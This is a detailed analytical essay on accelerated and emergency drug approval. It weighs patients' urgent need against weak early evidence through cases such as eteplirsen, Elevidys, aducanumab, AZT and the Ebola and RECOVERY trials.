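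Early approval seems to have helped patients with rare diseases more than other patients. Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that* attributes 145,413 of the 263,000 life-years gained to drugs with orphan designation, a US status for treatments of rare diseases, although only 264,061 of the patients received them. That is about 6.6 months per patient, compared with 2.2 for the rest. The company paid for these figures, and a narrow subtype of a common cancer can qualify as rare, but the figures fit the argument that people with rare diseases have fewer alternatives and so more to gain.

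Medicare spent an extra 20.1 billion dollars on the 90 uses, or about 263,000 dollars per year of life gained. American assessors commonly treat 100,000 to 150,000 dollars per life-year as good value. At 150,000 dollars each, the same money would have bought about 134,000 life-years, if Medicare could have spent it that way. About 59 per cent of the extra spending went on uses with no survival benefit. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months in their analysis, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life-year fell to about 179,000 dollars.

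### Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto

Companies usually withdraw a failed drug when FDA asks them to. They have contested a proposed withdrawal only three times, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

Avastin, already on sale for other cancers, won accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the disease's progression. Later trials didn't confirm a worthwhile delay, and none found that patients lived longer, partly because the treatment killed some of them. FDA announced in late 2010 that it would withdraw the breast cancer approval. Genentech appealed, and the process took 11 months. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for breast cancer afterwards because it stayed on the market for its other uses.

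In 2011, FDA gave early approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. No other drug was approved for this. In a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, Makena neither reduced premature births nor helped the babies. Its maker argued that it might still work for women at the highest risk. FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, 30 months after proposing to do so, and the commissioner called it tragic that medicine had found no effective treatment. The need was as great as it had been in 2011, but the evidence now pointed to no benefit that could justify the risk of side effects.

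The FDA took seven months to withdraw its approval of Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, using powers that Congress added in 2022. In the confirmatory trial, the cancer took longer to progress on Pepaxto than on a standard drug, 6.8 months compared with 4.9. But patients on Pepaxto died sooner, after a median of 19.8 months compared with 25, though this difference could have been due to chance. A regulator who looked only at progression would have converted the drug's early approval to full approval.

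The drop from 30 months to seven is encouraging, but it comes from a single case. The seven-month count starts with FDA's formal proposal in July 2023, two years after the agency had warned doctors about the trial. The company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so patients gained little from the faster procedure.

Withdrawing a drug that was approved early can take years even without a formal dispute. FDA gave Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, early approval in 2016. In 2024, after the confirmatory trial failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, FDA refused to grant full approval but let the drug stay on sale while it reviewed more data. The company withdrew Ocaliva in 2025, at FDA's request, after further safety problems.

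It is too early to measure what the 2022 reform has done for patients. Conversion to full approval takes about three years, so FDA has only recently begun to settle the first accelerated approvals granted under the new law, and withdrawals had already started to rise in 2021, before the reform. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from companies, insurers, patient groups and elsewhere, who mostly approved of the changes, but their opinions don't show how patients have fared. There is better evidence on the rule that confirmatory trials be underway. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) reports that companies completed these trials faster if they had begun them before accelerated approval. Some of that difference is probably selection, because a company that expects its drug to work has more reason to start the trial early.

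### Conditional authorisation in Europe

Conditional authorisations in Europe must be renewed every year, which ought to make it easier to remove a failed drug from the market. The European Medicines Agency counted 30 granted in the first ten years, to mid-2016. Eleven had become ordinary authorisations, after about four years on average. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, 17 were still conditional, and the authorities had revoked none.

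European regulators revoked their approval of olaratumab, a drug for soft-tissue sarcoma, in 2019. Both Europe and the United States had approved it early, in 2016, after a randomised trial of 133 patients. Those who took it lived a median of 26.5 months, compared with 14.7 months for those who didn't. In the confirmatory trial of 509 patients, the medians were 20.4 months with the drug and 19.7 months without it. The early trial measured survival itself, so the different results can't be explained by a surrogate measure that failed to predict survival. The early trial was small, and chance probably produced most of the difference it found.

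A drug withdrawn after early approval may still work. In early 2024 the EU declined to renew belantamab mafodotin, a myeloma drug that had failed to beat an existing treatment. It returned in 2025, in combination with other drugs, after further trials succeeded. Peter Marks, then a senior FDA official, said of another cancer drug in HMP Global Learning Network's *Every Second Counts* that a trial's design can hide a real effect. The EU gave Pepaxto an ordinary authorisation in 2022, for a narrower group of patients, based on much the same data that led FDA to remove it.

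Drugs approved early in Europe have also tended to add less to existing care. Ryan's *Retrospective Study Suggests Large Proportion of EU-Approved Oncology Drugs* describes a study of 131 cancer drugs with 166 uses, approved between 1995 and 2020. Many offered little or no added benefit, particularly those approved through an expedited route. Even drugs with little added benefit recovered their estimated development costs within a few years. A company can therefore profit from an early approval before anyone knows whether the drug was worth having, and yearly renewal changes that only if regulators are willing to refuse it.

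### If the drugs had waited

None of these studies has a comparison group of similar drugs that regulators held back. Both life-year estimates instead assume that, without early approval, each drug would have become available on the day FDA converted it to regular approval. But early approval can slow the confirmatory trial. If a trial that took three years would have taken two without early approval, a third of the waiting time that the estimates attribute to early approval would disappear. Even without early approval, some patients would also have received the drug through expanded access.

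The estimates could instead be too low. Small companies often need revenue from an early approval to pay for further trials, and some would have dropped a drug rather than wait. Patients who benefited from such a drug would then never have received it. Drugs that companies never developed don't appear in any of the cohorts.

In 2020, about a quarter of Medicare patients in early access were taking a drug for a use that companies later withdrew, a larger share than in earlier years. Naci and colleagues suggest that FDA may have accepted weaker evidence, trials may have run late, or regulators may have been slow to act. The share could also have risen because regulators pursued failed drugs that they would once have left on the market. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the older drugs that FDA left on the market would have failed a proper trial.

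## Disputed approvals in which need was weighed against weak evidence

The table compares six well-known treatments by the severity of the need, the alternatives, the early evidence and what happened later. It looks at individual treatments because a success rate averaged over a hundred drugs doesn't show how officials decided on any one of them when patients were desperate and the data were limited.

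| Treatment and year of first US approval | Need | Alternatives | Early evidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZT for AIDS, 1987 | Death, typically within a year or two | None against the virus | One death on the drug, 19 on placebo | Benefit faded with time; no gain from starting before symptoms |
| Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia, 2001 | Death, usually after several years | Interferon; a transplant for some | Normal blood counts in 53 of 54 patients | Most patients alive after ten years |
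| Eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, 2016 | Boys stop walking and die young | Steroids | Slight rise in a missing muscle protein | No proof of benefit; two related drugs missed their trial's goal |
| Elevidys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, 2023 | The same | Steroids; eteplirsen or a related drug for some | Muscles made an engineered protein | Main trial missed its goal; two patients died |
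| Aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, 2021 | Loss of memory and independence, then death | Drugs that ease symptoms | Less plaque in the brain; two trials in conflict | Maker dropped it before the confirmatory trial ended |
| Elamipretide for Barth syndrome, 2025 | Heart failure in infancy, early death | No approved drug | Stronger knee muscles in a trial of 12 people | Not yet known |

### AZT and imatinib

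In 1986 an American with AIDS typically lived for about a year after diagnosis, and doctors had no drug that acted on the virus. The drug company Burroughs Wellcome randomly assigned 282 patients with AIDS or a serious related illness to AZT or a placebo for 24 weeks. In September, before most patients had finished the 24 weeks, independent monitors reviewed the deaths. One of the 145 patients on AZT had died, compared with 19 of the 137 on placebo. If AZT had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in 50,000 trials. The company stopped the trial and offered AZT to everyone in it. More than 4,000 other patients received the drug before the FDA approved it in March 1987.

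AZT was also toxic. About one patient in five needed repeated blood transfusions at the original dose, which doctors later cut by more than half. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit accelerated approval with early access to HIV drugs, but that can only be true of later drugs, because accelerated approval did not exist until 1992. AZT had reduced deaths in a randomised trial, but the trial was too short to show how long the benefit would last or whether healthier people would share it.

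In 1990 the FDA extended its approval of AZT to people who had HIV but no symptoms, after an American trial found that the drug delayed AIDS over about a year. The Concorde trial, in Britain, Ireland and France, followed 1,749 such people for longer. Half started AZT at once, and half waited until they fell ill or lost CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. After three years, 92 per cent of those who started at once were alive, compared with 94 per cent of those who waited, and 18 per cent of each group had developed AIDS or died. Yet those who started at once kept higher CD4 counts, which many doctors had taken as a sign that the drug was working.

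Concorde tested AZT in people who were still well, so it didn't overturn the 1986 result, although some critics of the drug claimed it did. People at that stage had less to gain from AZT and faced the same side effects. Doctors got lasting control of HIV only when they began combining several drugs in 1996, probably too late for most of the people who had taken AZT in 1987.

Imatinib is an even clearer success, although the need was less urgent. People with chronic myeloid leukaemia usually lived for several years, interferon helped some of them, and a bone marrow transplant could cure those who had a donor and survived the procedure. In nearly all patients, the same two chromosomes have swapped pieces, creating an enzyme that makes white blood cells multiply. Imatinib blocks that enzyme. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who had taken an adequate dose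 after interferon had failed. The trial had no comparison group, but one was hardly necessary, because even if half of these patients would have recovered normal counts anyway, a result that good would occur by chance about once in 300 trillion trials.

The FDA approved imatinib in May 2001, less than three months after the company applied. In a randomised trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients, 76 per cent of those on imatinib had no detectable leukaemic chromosome after 18 months, compared with about 14 per cent of those on interferon plus another drug. About 83 per cent of the imatinib group were alive after ten years.

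### Eteplirsen and a protein below 1 per cent of normal

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease lack dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscles as they contract, so fat and scar tissue gradually replace their muscle. They lose the ability to walk and usually die of heart or lung failure between their teens and their thirties. The dystrophin gene consists of segments called exons, and if some are missing, the cell may be unable to read the rest. The drug eteplirsen makes the cell skip exon 51 as well, which lets it read the remaining exons in about 13 per cent of patients. The cell can then produce a shortened dystrophin like that in Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease.

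The dispute at FDA was about the evidence for eteplirsen. Nobody there questioned the need, which *Eteplirsen for treatment of Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Woodcock and Dunn, 2016) called "profound". The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had given eight boys eteplirsen and four a placebo for 24 weeks, then given all 12 the drug. The boys on eteplirsen did not walk further in six minutes than the boys on placebo. But a 2013 paper and a company press release reported that dystrophin had returned in a large share of the treated boys' muscle fibres. Many families concluded that the drug worked, and Sarepta then argued that a placebo-controlled trial was no longer feasible.

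That measurement was poor. Laboratory staff had stained slices of muscle and counted a fibre as positive if it contained any dystrophin, however little. When three pathologists reread the images for FDA without knowing which boy or date each came from, most of the effect disappeared. On a Western blot, which measures the amount of protein, dystrophin averaged 0.93 per cent of the normal level after about three and a half years of treatment. Most of the boys had no usable sample from before treatment, so FDA asked for before-and-after samples from another study. In 12 boys from that study, 48 weeks of eteplirsen had raised dystrophin by an amount equal to about 0.3 per cent of the normal level.

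Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre, wanted to approve eteplirsen, but the reviewers and Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the drug, did not. Unger appealed, and the acting chief scientist examined the dispute. Her report, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), sets out both sides, and FDA published it with the two officials' memos.

Unger and the reviewers relied on experts who thought dystrophin had to reach about 10 per cent of normal before patients would notice a difference. Woodcock replied that nobody had established such a threshold. She suspected the figure came from older staining methods, which tended to read about ten percentage points too high. Boys with certain other mutations seemed to make a trace of dystrophin naturally and walked for about two years longer than most, although a Western blot had found none in the four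 who were tested. She also found that, in the 12-boy trial, boys with more dystrophin had lost less ability on a scale of everyday movements. She argued that a drug needn't turn Duchenne into Becker dystrophy to be worth having, because six more months of walking would matter a great deal to a boy.

Unger thought the increase far too small. Dystrophin holds muscle together, and he doubted that a trace of it could do much. He compared the effect to clearing 1/32 of an inch from ten inches of snow. In one study of Becker patients, all four with less than 10 per cent of normal dystrophin had weak muscles and early symptoms. Of the five boys in the eteplirsen trial who best kept their walking distance, two had the most dystrophin but three had almost none. Over three and a half years, the treated boys declined much as untreated boys do.

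The families' case rested on urgency as well as data, because a boy who loses the ability to walk during a trial won't regain it when the result arrives. More than 50 people registered to speak at the public meeting in April 2016, and many families believed they could see the drug working. Woodcock thought the reviewers had played down these views. She admitted that the study was badly flawed but said she did not want to hold the flaws "against the patients", who would suffer most if FDA rejected a drug that worked.

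The families knew their sons better than any reviewer did, but they also knew the boys were taking the drug, which could have influenced the results of a walking test that depends partly on effort and encouragement. Unger recalled a heart operation from the 1990s in which surgeons used a laser to burn channels through the heart muscle of patients with severe chest pain and no other option. Patients reported great relief. Later trials that compared the operation with a sham procedure found no benefit, and a review found that 6.8 per cent of patients died within 30 days of the operation, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who did not have it.

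Eteplirsen was much safer than that, but boys needed weekly infusions, often through an implanted line that could cause infections. Unger feared that some would stop taking steroids, which probably helped them, and he expected boys already on eteplirsen to be reluctant to join trials of better drugs. He proposed instead to randomly assign boys to the existing dose or a much higher one, because animal studies suggested that the existing dose was too low. Other boys could meanwhile get the drug through expanded access, with Sarepta recovering its costs. This would have met much of the families' demand without the FDA declaring that the drug probably worked.

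Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. That was a real concern for patients, but it had no bearing on whether 0.3 per cent of a protein would help them. Borio agreed with Unger on the science and accused Sarepta of "serious irresponsibility" over its publicity. Borio's board worried that Woodcock had discouraged debate by making her view clear so early.

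FDA's outside advisers had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. The six in favour included two patient representatives and a consumer representative. Commissioner Robert Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. He said he lacked the technical expertise to settle the question, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. FDA approved the drug as Exondys 51 in September 2016.

### Ten years without an answer

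When FDA approved Exondys 51, Woodcock said the agency eagerly awaited a confirmatory trial (Fortune, 2016). But according to BioPharma Dive, the study FDA required tests only whether higher doses do better, not whether the drug slows the disease. Equal results at two doses could mean that both work or that neither does. A larger study followed 79 treated boys for 96 weeks, but the EU Clinical Trials Register lists it as neither randomised nor blinded. European regulators refused to authorise the drug in 2018. Sarepta had still not applied for full approval in mid-2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *SRPT Stock Climbs After Sarepta Seeks Permanent FDA Nod*.

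The best evidence comes from two sister drugs, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, which make cells skip other exons. In November 2025, Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) reported the results of ESSENCE, a nine-year placebo-controlled trial of both drugs in 225 boys. After 96 weeks, the treated boys were 0.05 steps per second faster than the placebo group at climbing four steps. If the drugs had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 31 per cent of the time.

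Sarepta blamed the pandemic, which affected some of the boys in the trial. Of those boys, 43 per cent missed consecutive doses, according to Duchenne UK's *Exon skipping trial for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*. In *Sarepta Provides Regulatory Update on AMONDYS 45® and VYONDYS 53®* (2026), the company excluded 23 boys whose first climbing test fell in the pandemic period. This raised the difference, by then revised to 0.06, to 0.12, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

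Leaving out those 23 boys, a tenth of the total, doubles the average, so the treated boys among them must have done worse than the placebo boys by something like half a step per second. Missed doses could explain why the drug didn't help them, but not why they did worse than boys who had never taken it. Chance is the likelier explanation, and nobody would have proposed leaving these boys out if the treated ones had happened to do better.

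Sarepta also cites a study of patients outside the trial in which Vyondys was associated with a 7.5-year delay in needing a ventilator at night. The delay is longer than Vyondys has been on sale, so differences between the treated and untreated patients probably account for some of it. FDA has accepted applications for full approval of both drugs and expects to decide by 28 February 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*.

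Unger predicted that eteplirsen would stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed its benefit, and so far he has been right. His fear that it would deter better drugs looks exaggerated. Dyne Therapeutics has tested a competing drug for the same group of boys and reported dystrophin at 8.72 per cent of normal, according to BioSpace's *Dyne's Duchenne Exon Skipping Oligomer Shows 'Differentiated' Clinical Effect*. That is much higher than the level reported for eteplirsen, although the comparison is rough because laboratories measure dystrophin differently.

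### Elevidys, a treatment nobody can stop

Elevidys, also made by Sarepta, is a gene therapy for Duchenne. In a single infusion, a modified virus carries instructions for a very short form of dystrophin into the muscles. In June 2023 FDA gave it accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds who could walk, because treated boys made the engineered protein. Nobody is born with that protein, so doctors couldn't learn from untreated patients how much of it a boy needs.

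The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, assigned 125 boys aged four to seven to Elevidys or placebo. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and the placebo boys 1.9. Both groups improved because boys of that age are still learning new movements. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance, so the trial missed its main goal. The treated boys did better than the placebo boys on some secondary tests. For example, they got up from the floor about 0.6 seconds faster.

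Peter Marks, then head of FDA's centre for biological products, found these secondary results convincing. His reviewers did not, because a trial with many measures often produces a few good results by chance. A useless treatment tested in five independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, has a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one. Marks overruled the reviewers in June 2024, and FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

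The patients who could no longer walk had the most urgent need, since they were losing the use of their arms and lungs, but the EMBARK trial had not included any patients who could not walk. They were also older and heavier, and because doctors set the dose by weight, they received more virus. In March and June 2025, two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. A third patient died after receiving another of Sarepta's gene therapies, for a different muscle disease.

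On 18 July FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first but agreed a few days later. On 28 July FDA allowed it to resume shipments for patients who could walk, after concluding that Elevidys had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. In November the agency limited the approval to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning, about liver failure. Elevidys was still on sale in spring 2026. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) said then that it was testing a drug that suppresses the immune system, hoping to offer the therapy again to patients who cannot walk.

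The company also announced good three-year results from EMBARK in January 2026. But the boys in the placebo group had received Elevidys after the first year, so the trial no longer had an untreated group. The company instead compared treated boys with boys from other studies, matched for age, height, steroid use and movement scores, according to the families' organisation PPMD (2026). Matching can't remove differences between the groups that nobody recorded.

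A boy can stop taking eteplirsen if a trial shows that it doesn't work, but Elevidys stays in his body. The antibodies he forms against the virus that delivers it will probably rule out a second dose or a better gene therapy of the same kind. The FDA can withdraw Elevidys, but that would only help boys who haven't had it yet. When a treatment can't be reversed, the evidence before release matters more than the promise of a trial afterwards. Its $3.2 million price strengthens the case for waiting.

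### Aducanumab and the change of route

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, its maker, ran two identical trials of about 1,640 people each, and stopped both in March 2019 when an early analysis predicted failure. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than the placebo group, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The same dose did not slow decline in the other trial.

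Biogen applied for ordinary approval, and senior FDA staff favoured it, but the agency's statistician did not. In November 2020 ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers said it wasn't reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. They reasoned that when two identical trials disagree, picking the better one is unscientific unless something explains the difference. They did not accept Biogen's explanation, which was mostly that more patients in the successful trial had received the full dose for long enough.

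FDA had told the advisers that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate, but in June 2021 it granted accelerated approval because it considered a reduction in amyloid reasonably likely to predict slower decline. Three advisers resigned. Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that a House of Representatives investigation later raised the possibility that FDA had used accelerated approval to get around the weak clinical evidence.

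Patients and their families had good reasons to want the drug. About six million Americans had the disease, existing drugs only eased symptoms temporarily, and someone in the early stages might be past the point of benefit by the time a new trial ended. The Alzheimer's Association campaigned for approval. But about a third of the people on the high dose had brain swelling, mostly without symptoms. The drug was priced at $56,000 a year, so treating a million people would have cost $56 billion annually. The disease was also common enough that another trial could be run.

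In 2022 Medicare decided to pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen abandoned it and its confirmatory trial, saying that it wanted to use the money elsewhere. Nobody knows whether aducanumab works. It may, because lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people, though the benefit was small, at 27 per cent or 0.45 points. FDA therefore had some reason to rely on amyloid removal as a surrogate, but it took a proper trial of another drug to show this.

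### Elamipretide and a disease with 150 patients

Barth syndrome is a genetic disease that damages mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. It mostly affects boys and often begins with heart failure in infancy. Around 150 people in the United States have it, according to Stealth BioTherapeutics (2025), which makes the drug elamipretide.

A conventional trial needs more people than that suggests. To detect an average improvement δ when patients' results vary by σ, a trial with two separate groups needs roughly 31.4 × (σ ÷ δ)² people in all. In a crossover trial each person takes both the drug and the placebo, in random order, so that nobody has to be compared with a stranger. The number falls to

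15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ ÷ δ)²

where ρ measures how closely a person's results on two occasions agree. If the improvement is half of σ and ρ is 0.8, the trial with separate groups needs about 125 people, most of the patients in the country. The crossover trial needs 13.

Stealth ran a crossover trial of elamipretide with 12 people aged 12 or over, who took the drug and the placebo for 12 weeks each. They did not walk further or feel less tired on the drug than on the placebo. Their walking improved only afterwards, when everyone knew they were taking the drug. Crossover trials suit drugs that work and wear off quickly, so if elamipretide takes many months to act, 12 weeks may have been too short to show a real benefit. Hope and practice could also explain the later gains.

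The FDA's advisers voted 10–6 in October 2024 that a drug for Barth syndrome was effective. The agency rejected it the following May, as Carey (2025) notes in *Stealth wins US FDA approval of first Barth syndrome drug*, but approved it in September under the name Forzinity. This time the agency relied on the strength of the muscle that straightens the knee, which it considers reasonably likely to predict that patients will stand or walk more easily. The FDA requires a randomised, placebo-controlled trial after approval.

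The approval covers only patients who weigh at least 30 kilograms, about the weight of a nine-year-old. According to Stealth, 85 per cent of early deaths from Barth syndrome happen by the age of five. The approval therefore excludes the infants whose deaths make the need so severe, and improved knee strength in teenagers is weak evidence that the drug would protect an infant's heart. *Stealth Bio's Forzinity finally approved as first Barth syndrome therapy* (Barrie, 2025) reports that Stealth will work with FDA on extending the approval to lighter patients.

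Even with only 150 patients, FDA can require random assignment, as it has here, and follow-up of every patient who takes the drug, which is realistic with so few. Recruiting patients will be the hardest part now that the drug is on sale. A trial could recruit smaller children, who can't easily get the drug otherwise, but few parents would want a placebo for a child in heart failure. Another design enrolls people already taking the drug and randomly switches half of them to placebo for a limited time. Anyone who gets worse can go back to the drug.

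### Famous cases and ordinary ones

Among these six treatments, AZT and imatinib stand out for early effects too large to be luck. People whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed also thought that a large effect on the surrogate predicted success. Such an effect isn't enough, though, because aducanumab cleared a great deal of amyloid and its benefit to patients remained in doubt. The severity of the disease doesn't separate the successes from the rest, since all the diseases were grave. The availability of alternatives doesn't either, since imatinib's patients had more alternatives than the boys with Duchenne.

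Six cases can suggest such a pattern but not establish it, especially when people remember them because of how they turned out. The six are also unusual, since four involve drugs for muscle or brain diseases, whereas most accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs. Still, the eteplirsen case alone is enough to disprove the claim that approving a drug early guarantees finding out later whether it works.

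The most important cases for judging the FDA's caution are drugs that would have worked but that their makers dropped after the agency refused them. These cases are missing from the record because once a company abandons a drug, nobody runs the trial that would show it worked. Woodcock complained in 2016 that regulators give such mistaken refusals little thought, and historians can hardly study them without those trials.

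## Emergency authorisations and trials during epidemics

Sarepta said a placebo-controlled trial of eteplirsen was no longer feasible once so many families believed in the drug. Doctors in an epidemic can make a similar claim more forcefully, since their patients die within days and the outbreak may end before a trial does. West Africa's Ebola epidemic, which killed about 11,300 people between 2014 and 2016, set off a bitter argument about whether to run controlled trials in such conditions.

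### Randomising patients with Ebola

No drug or vaccine against Ebola had finished testing when the epidemic began. The most promising drug was ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies that had saved infected monkeys. Seven people received it in the summer of 2014 before the supply ran out. Two of them died, and the group was too small to show whether the drug had helped.

In *Randomised controlled trials for Ebola* (2014), Adebamowo and 16 colleagues argued against insisting on randomisation. Up to 70 per cent of patients were dying with the available care, mostly fluids and nursing. They thought doctors could not honestly claim to be unsure whether that care or a promising drug was better, and that few patients would accept random assignment. They also worried about public trust, which was already low. A family that hears a clinic is withholding a drug from half its patients may keep a sick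 relative at home, where others can catch the virus.

Three FDA officials, Cox, Borio and Temple, replied in *Evaluating Ebola Therapies* (2014) that death rates varied widely with the place, the month, the quality of nursing and how ill people were on arrival. If doctors gave everyone a drug and compared the results with those of earlier patients, they could easily adopt a useless drug or miss a harmful one. They argued that the control group in a randomised trial would not lose anything known to work, and that such a trial might be the fastest way to find an effective treatment.

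The FDA officials were right about the death rates. In the later trial of ZMapp, 37 per cent of the patients who received only standard care died. If their doctors had instead given everyone a useless drug and compared the results with the 70 per cent death rate of 2014, they would have concluded that it nearly halved deaths. Several teams ran trials without random assignment and learned little. One gave the antiviral favipiravir to 126 patients in Guinea and could not say whether it worked.

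But the critics had a point about asking people to accept nothing, and the most successful Ebola trials found ways to avoid it.

### Delayed vaccination in Guinea

A 2015 trial in Guinea offered the Ebola vaccine now sold as Ervebo to both the immediate and delayed groups. When a laboratory confirmed a new case, a team listed the patient's contacts and their contacts, a "ring" of about 90 people. The trial randomly assigned each ring to have its adults offered the vaccine at once or 21 days later. Ebola symptoms normally appear within 21 days of infection, so the delayed rings showed what happened without the vaccine.

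The investigators excluded cases that began in the first ten days, because those people had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them. After that, nobody who had received the vaccine at once fell ill in the 51 immediate rings, while 16 people fell ill in seven of the 47 delayed rings. If the vaccine had no effect, the chance that all seven affected rings would be delayed ones was about one in 220.

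The trial's famous figure of 100 per cent efficacy is too high, because it compares people who accepted the vaccine with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who would have refused it and may have been at higher risk. Comparing everyone eligible in both sets of rings gives about 65 per cent, with a margin of error that includes no benefit. But the 65 per cent figure understates the vaccine's effect, since a third of the eligible people in the immediate rings never took it. The vaccine probably works well, though the trial can't show exactly how well.

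Some of the 16 would have escaped Ebola if their rings had received the vaccine immediately. After about four months, independent monitors reviewed the early results and the investigators stopped delaying vaccination.

### ZMapp and the PALM trial

The makers of ZMapp had no doses in the autumn of 2014, when there were many patients. By the time a randomised trial began in March 2015, the epidemic was fading. The investigators wanted to enrol 200 patients but enrolled only 72. Of the 36 on ZMapp, 8 died (22 per cent), compared with 13 of the 35 with known outcomes on standard care alone (37 per cent). The investigators calculated a 91.2 per cent probability that ZMapp was better, below the 97.5 per cent threshold they had set in advance. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 140 patients per group to detect a difference that large, about four times as many as this one had.

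When Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, investigators used ZMapp as the comparison, so that every patient would receive an experimental drug. The PALM trial randomly assigned 681 patients to ZMapp, the antiviral remdesivir or one of two newer antibody treatments, mAb114 and REGN-EB3. The trial ran in a war zone where armed groups attacked treatment centres. In August 2019, less than nine months after the first patient joined, monitors recommended stopping the trial because the newer antibodies were clearly better. Within 28 days, about 50 per cent of patients on ZMapp and 53 per cent on remdesivir had died, compared with 35 per cent on mAb114 and 34 per cent on REGN-EB3. The FDA approved both newer antibodies in 2020.

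Patients given ZMapp died at more than twice the rate in the DRC as in West Africa. If the PALM investigators had skipped the comparison group and relied on the earlier trial, the 35 per cent death rate with mAb114 would have looked no better than the 37 per cent among patients who had received no drug. Doctors might then have rejected a treatment that prevents nearly a third of the deaths that occur with ZMapp.

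### WHO's conditions for unproven treatments

The World Health Organization (WHO) has rules for outbreaks in which doctors want to use an unproven treatment before a trial can start. A WHO panel accepted the idea in August 2014, and guidance in 2016 turned it into a procedure called monitored emergency use, or MEURI. It allows such use only if:

- no proven treatment exists, and nobody can start a trial immediately;
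- laboratory or animal data support the treatment, and a qualified scientific committee judges its likely benefits greater than its risks;
- the country's authorities and an ethics committee approve;
- staff have the means to limit the risks, and patients give informed consent;
- doctors monitor what happens and share the results quickly.

The list doesn't include severity as a reason to lower the evidence required. The rules assume a grave outbreak, and the decision depends on whether a trial is possible. A 2022 revision put more emphasis on moving to a trial as soon as one can begin. Unlike an American emergency use authorisation, the procedure always obliges doctors to record and share results.

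In 2018, while researchers prepared the PALM trial, Congolese doctors gave experimental drugs to more than 160 Ebola patients under these rules. This gave the patients a chance of benefit they would not otherwise have had. Researchers could not tell from their records which drug was best, because doctors had chosen which drug each patient received.

### Hydroxychloroquine, plasma and RECOVERY

The FDA had issued just over 20 emergency authorisations before COVID-19, according to the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, reports that the agency issued more than 400 in the pandemic's first thirteen months.

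One of the first emergency authorisations, on 28 March 2020, was for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that blocked the virus in laboratory dishes. The best-known study in patients, from France, had 36 participants. Its results left out one treated patient who had died and three who had gone into intensive care. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, later defended the decision by saying patients were dying in hospital with no standard treatment and none on the way. She also told the National Academies workshop that the authorisation covered only certain hospital patients who could not join a trial. That condition was sensible, but it can't have kept many people from getting the drug outside a trial, because the main American trial ran in just 34 hospitals.

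Britain instead tested the same drug in a randomised trial called RECOVERY, which Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford designed to be easy for overworked doctors to use. Horby had signed the 2014 paper against insisting on randomised Ebola trials. A doctor typed a few details into a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs. The patients who received usual care alone served as the comparison group for every drug. Staff filled in one short form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days, and national records supplied much of the rest. The country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients instead of prescribing unproven drugs outside the trial.

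The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, nine days after the first draft of the protocol. By mid-June, more than 11,500 patients from about 175 hospitals had joined.

| Treatment | Patients treated / on usual care | Deaths within 28 days, treated / usual care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 / 3,155 | 27.0% / 25.0% | No benefit |
| Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid | 2,104 / 4,321 | 22.9% / 25.7% | Fewer deaths |
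| Convalescent plasma | 5,795 / 5,763 | 24% / 24% | No benefit |

RECOVERY announced its hydroxychloroquine result on 5 June, 78 days after its first patient joined. The FDA revoked its emergency authorisation of the drug on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. A similar trial begun when the FDA issued the authorisation could therefore have produced a result by the time the authorisation ended.

Dexamethasone helped most among patients on ventilators, the group in greatest need. Of these patients, 29.3 per cent died with it and 41.4 per cent without it, so it saved about one in eight. WHO had advised against routine steroids for COVID-19, and without a trial many doctors would have kept withholding them. If the 4,321 patients randomised to usual care had all received the steroid, about 120 fewer would probably have died. But nobody knew in March that it worked, and the same argument for treating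 everyone without a trial would have led doctors to give them all hydroxychloroquine.

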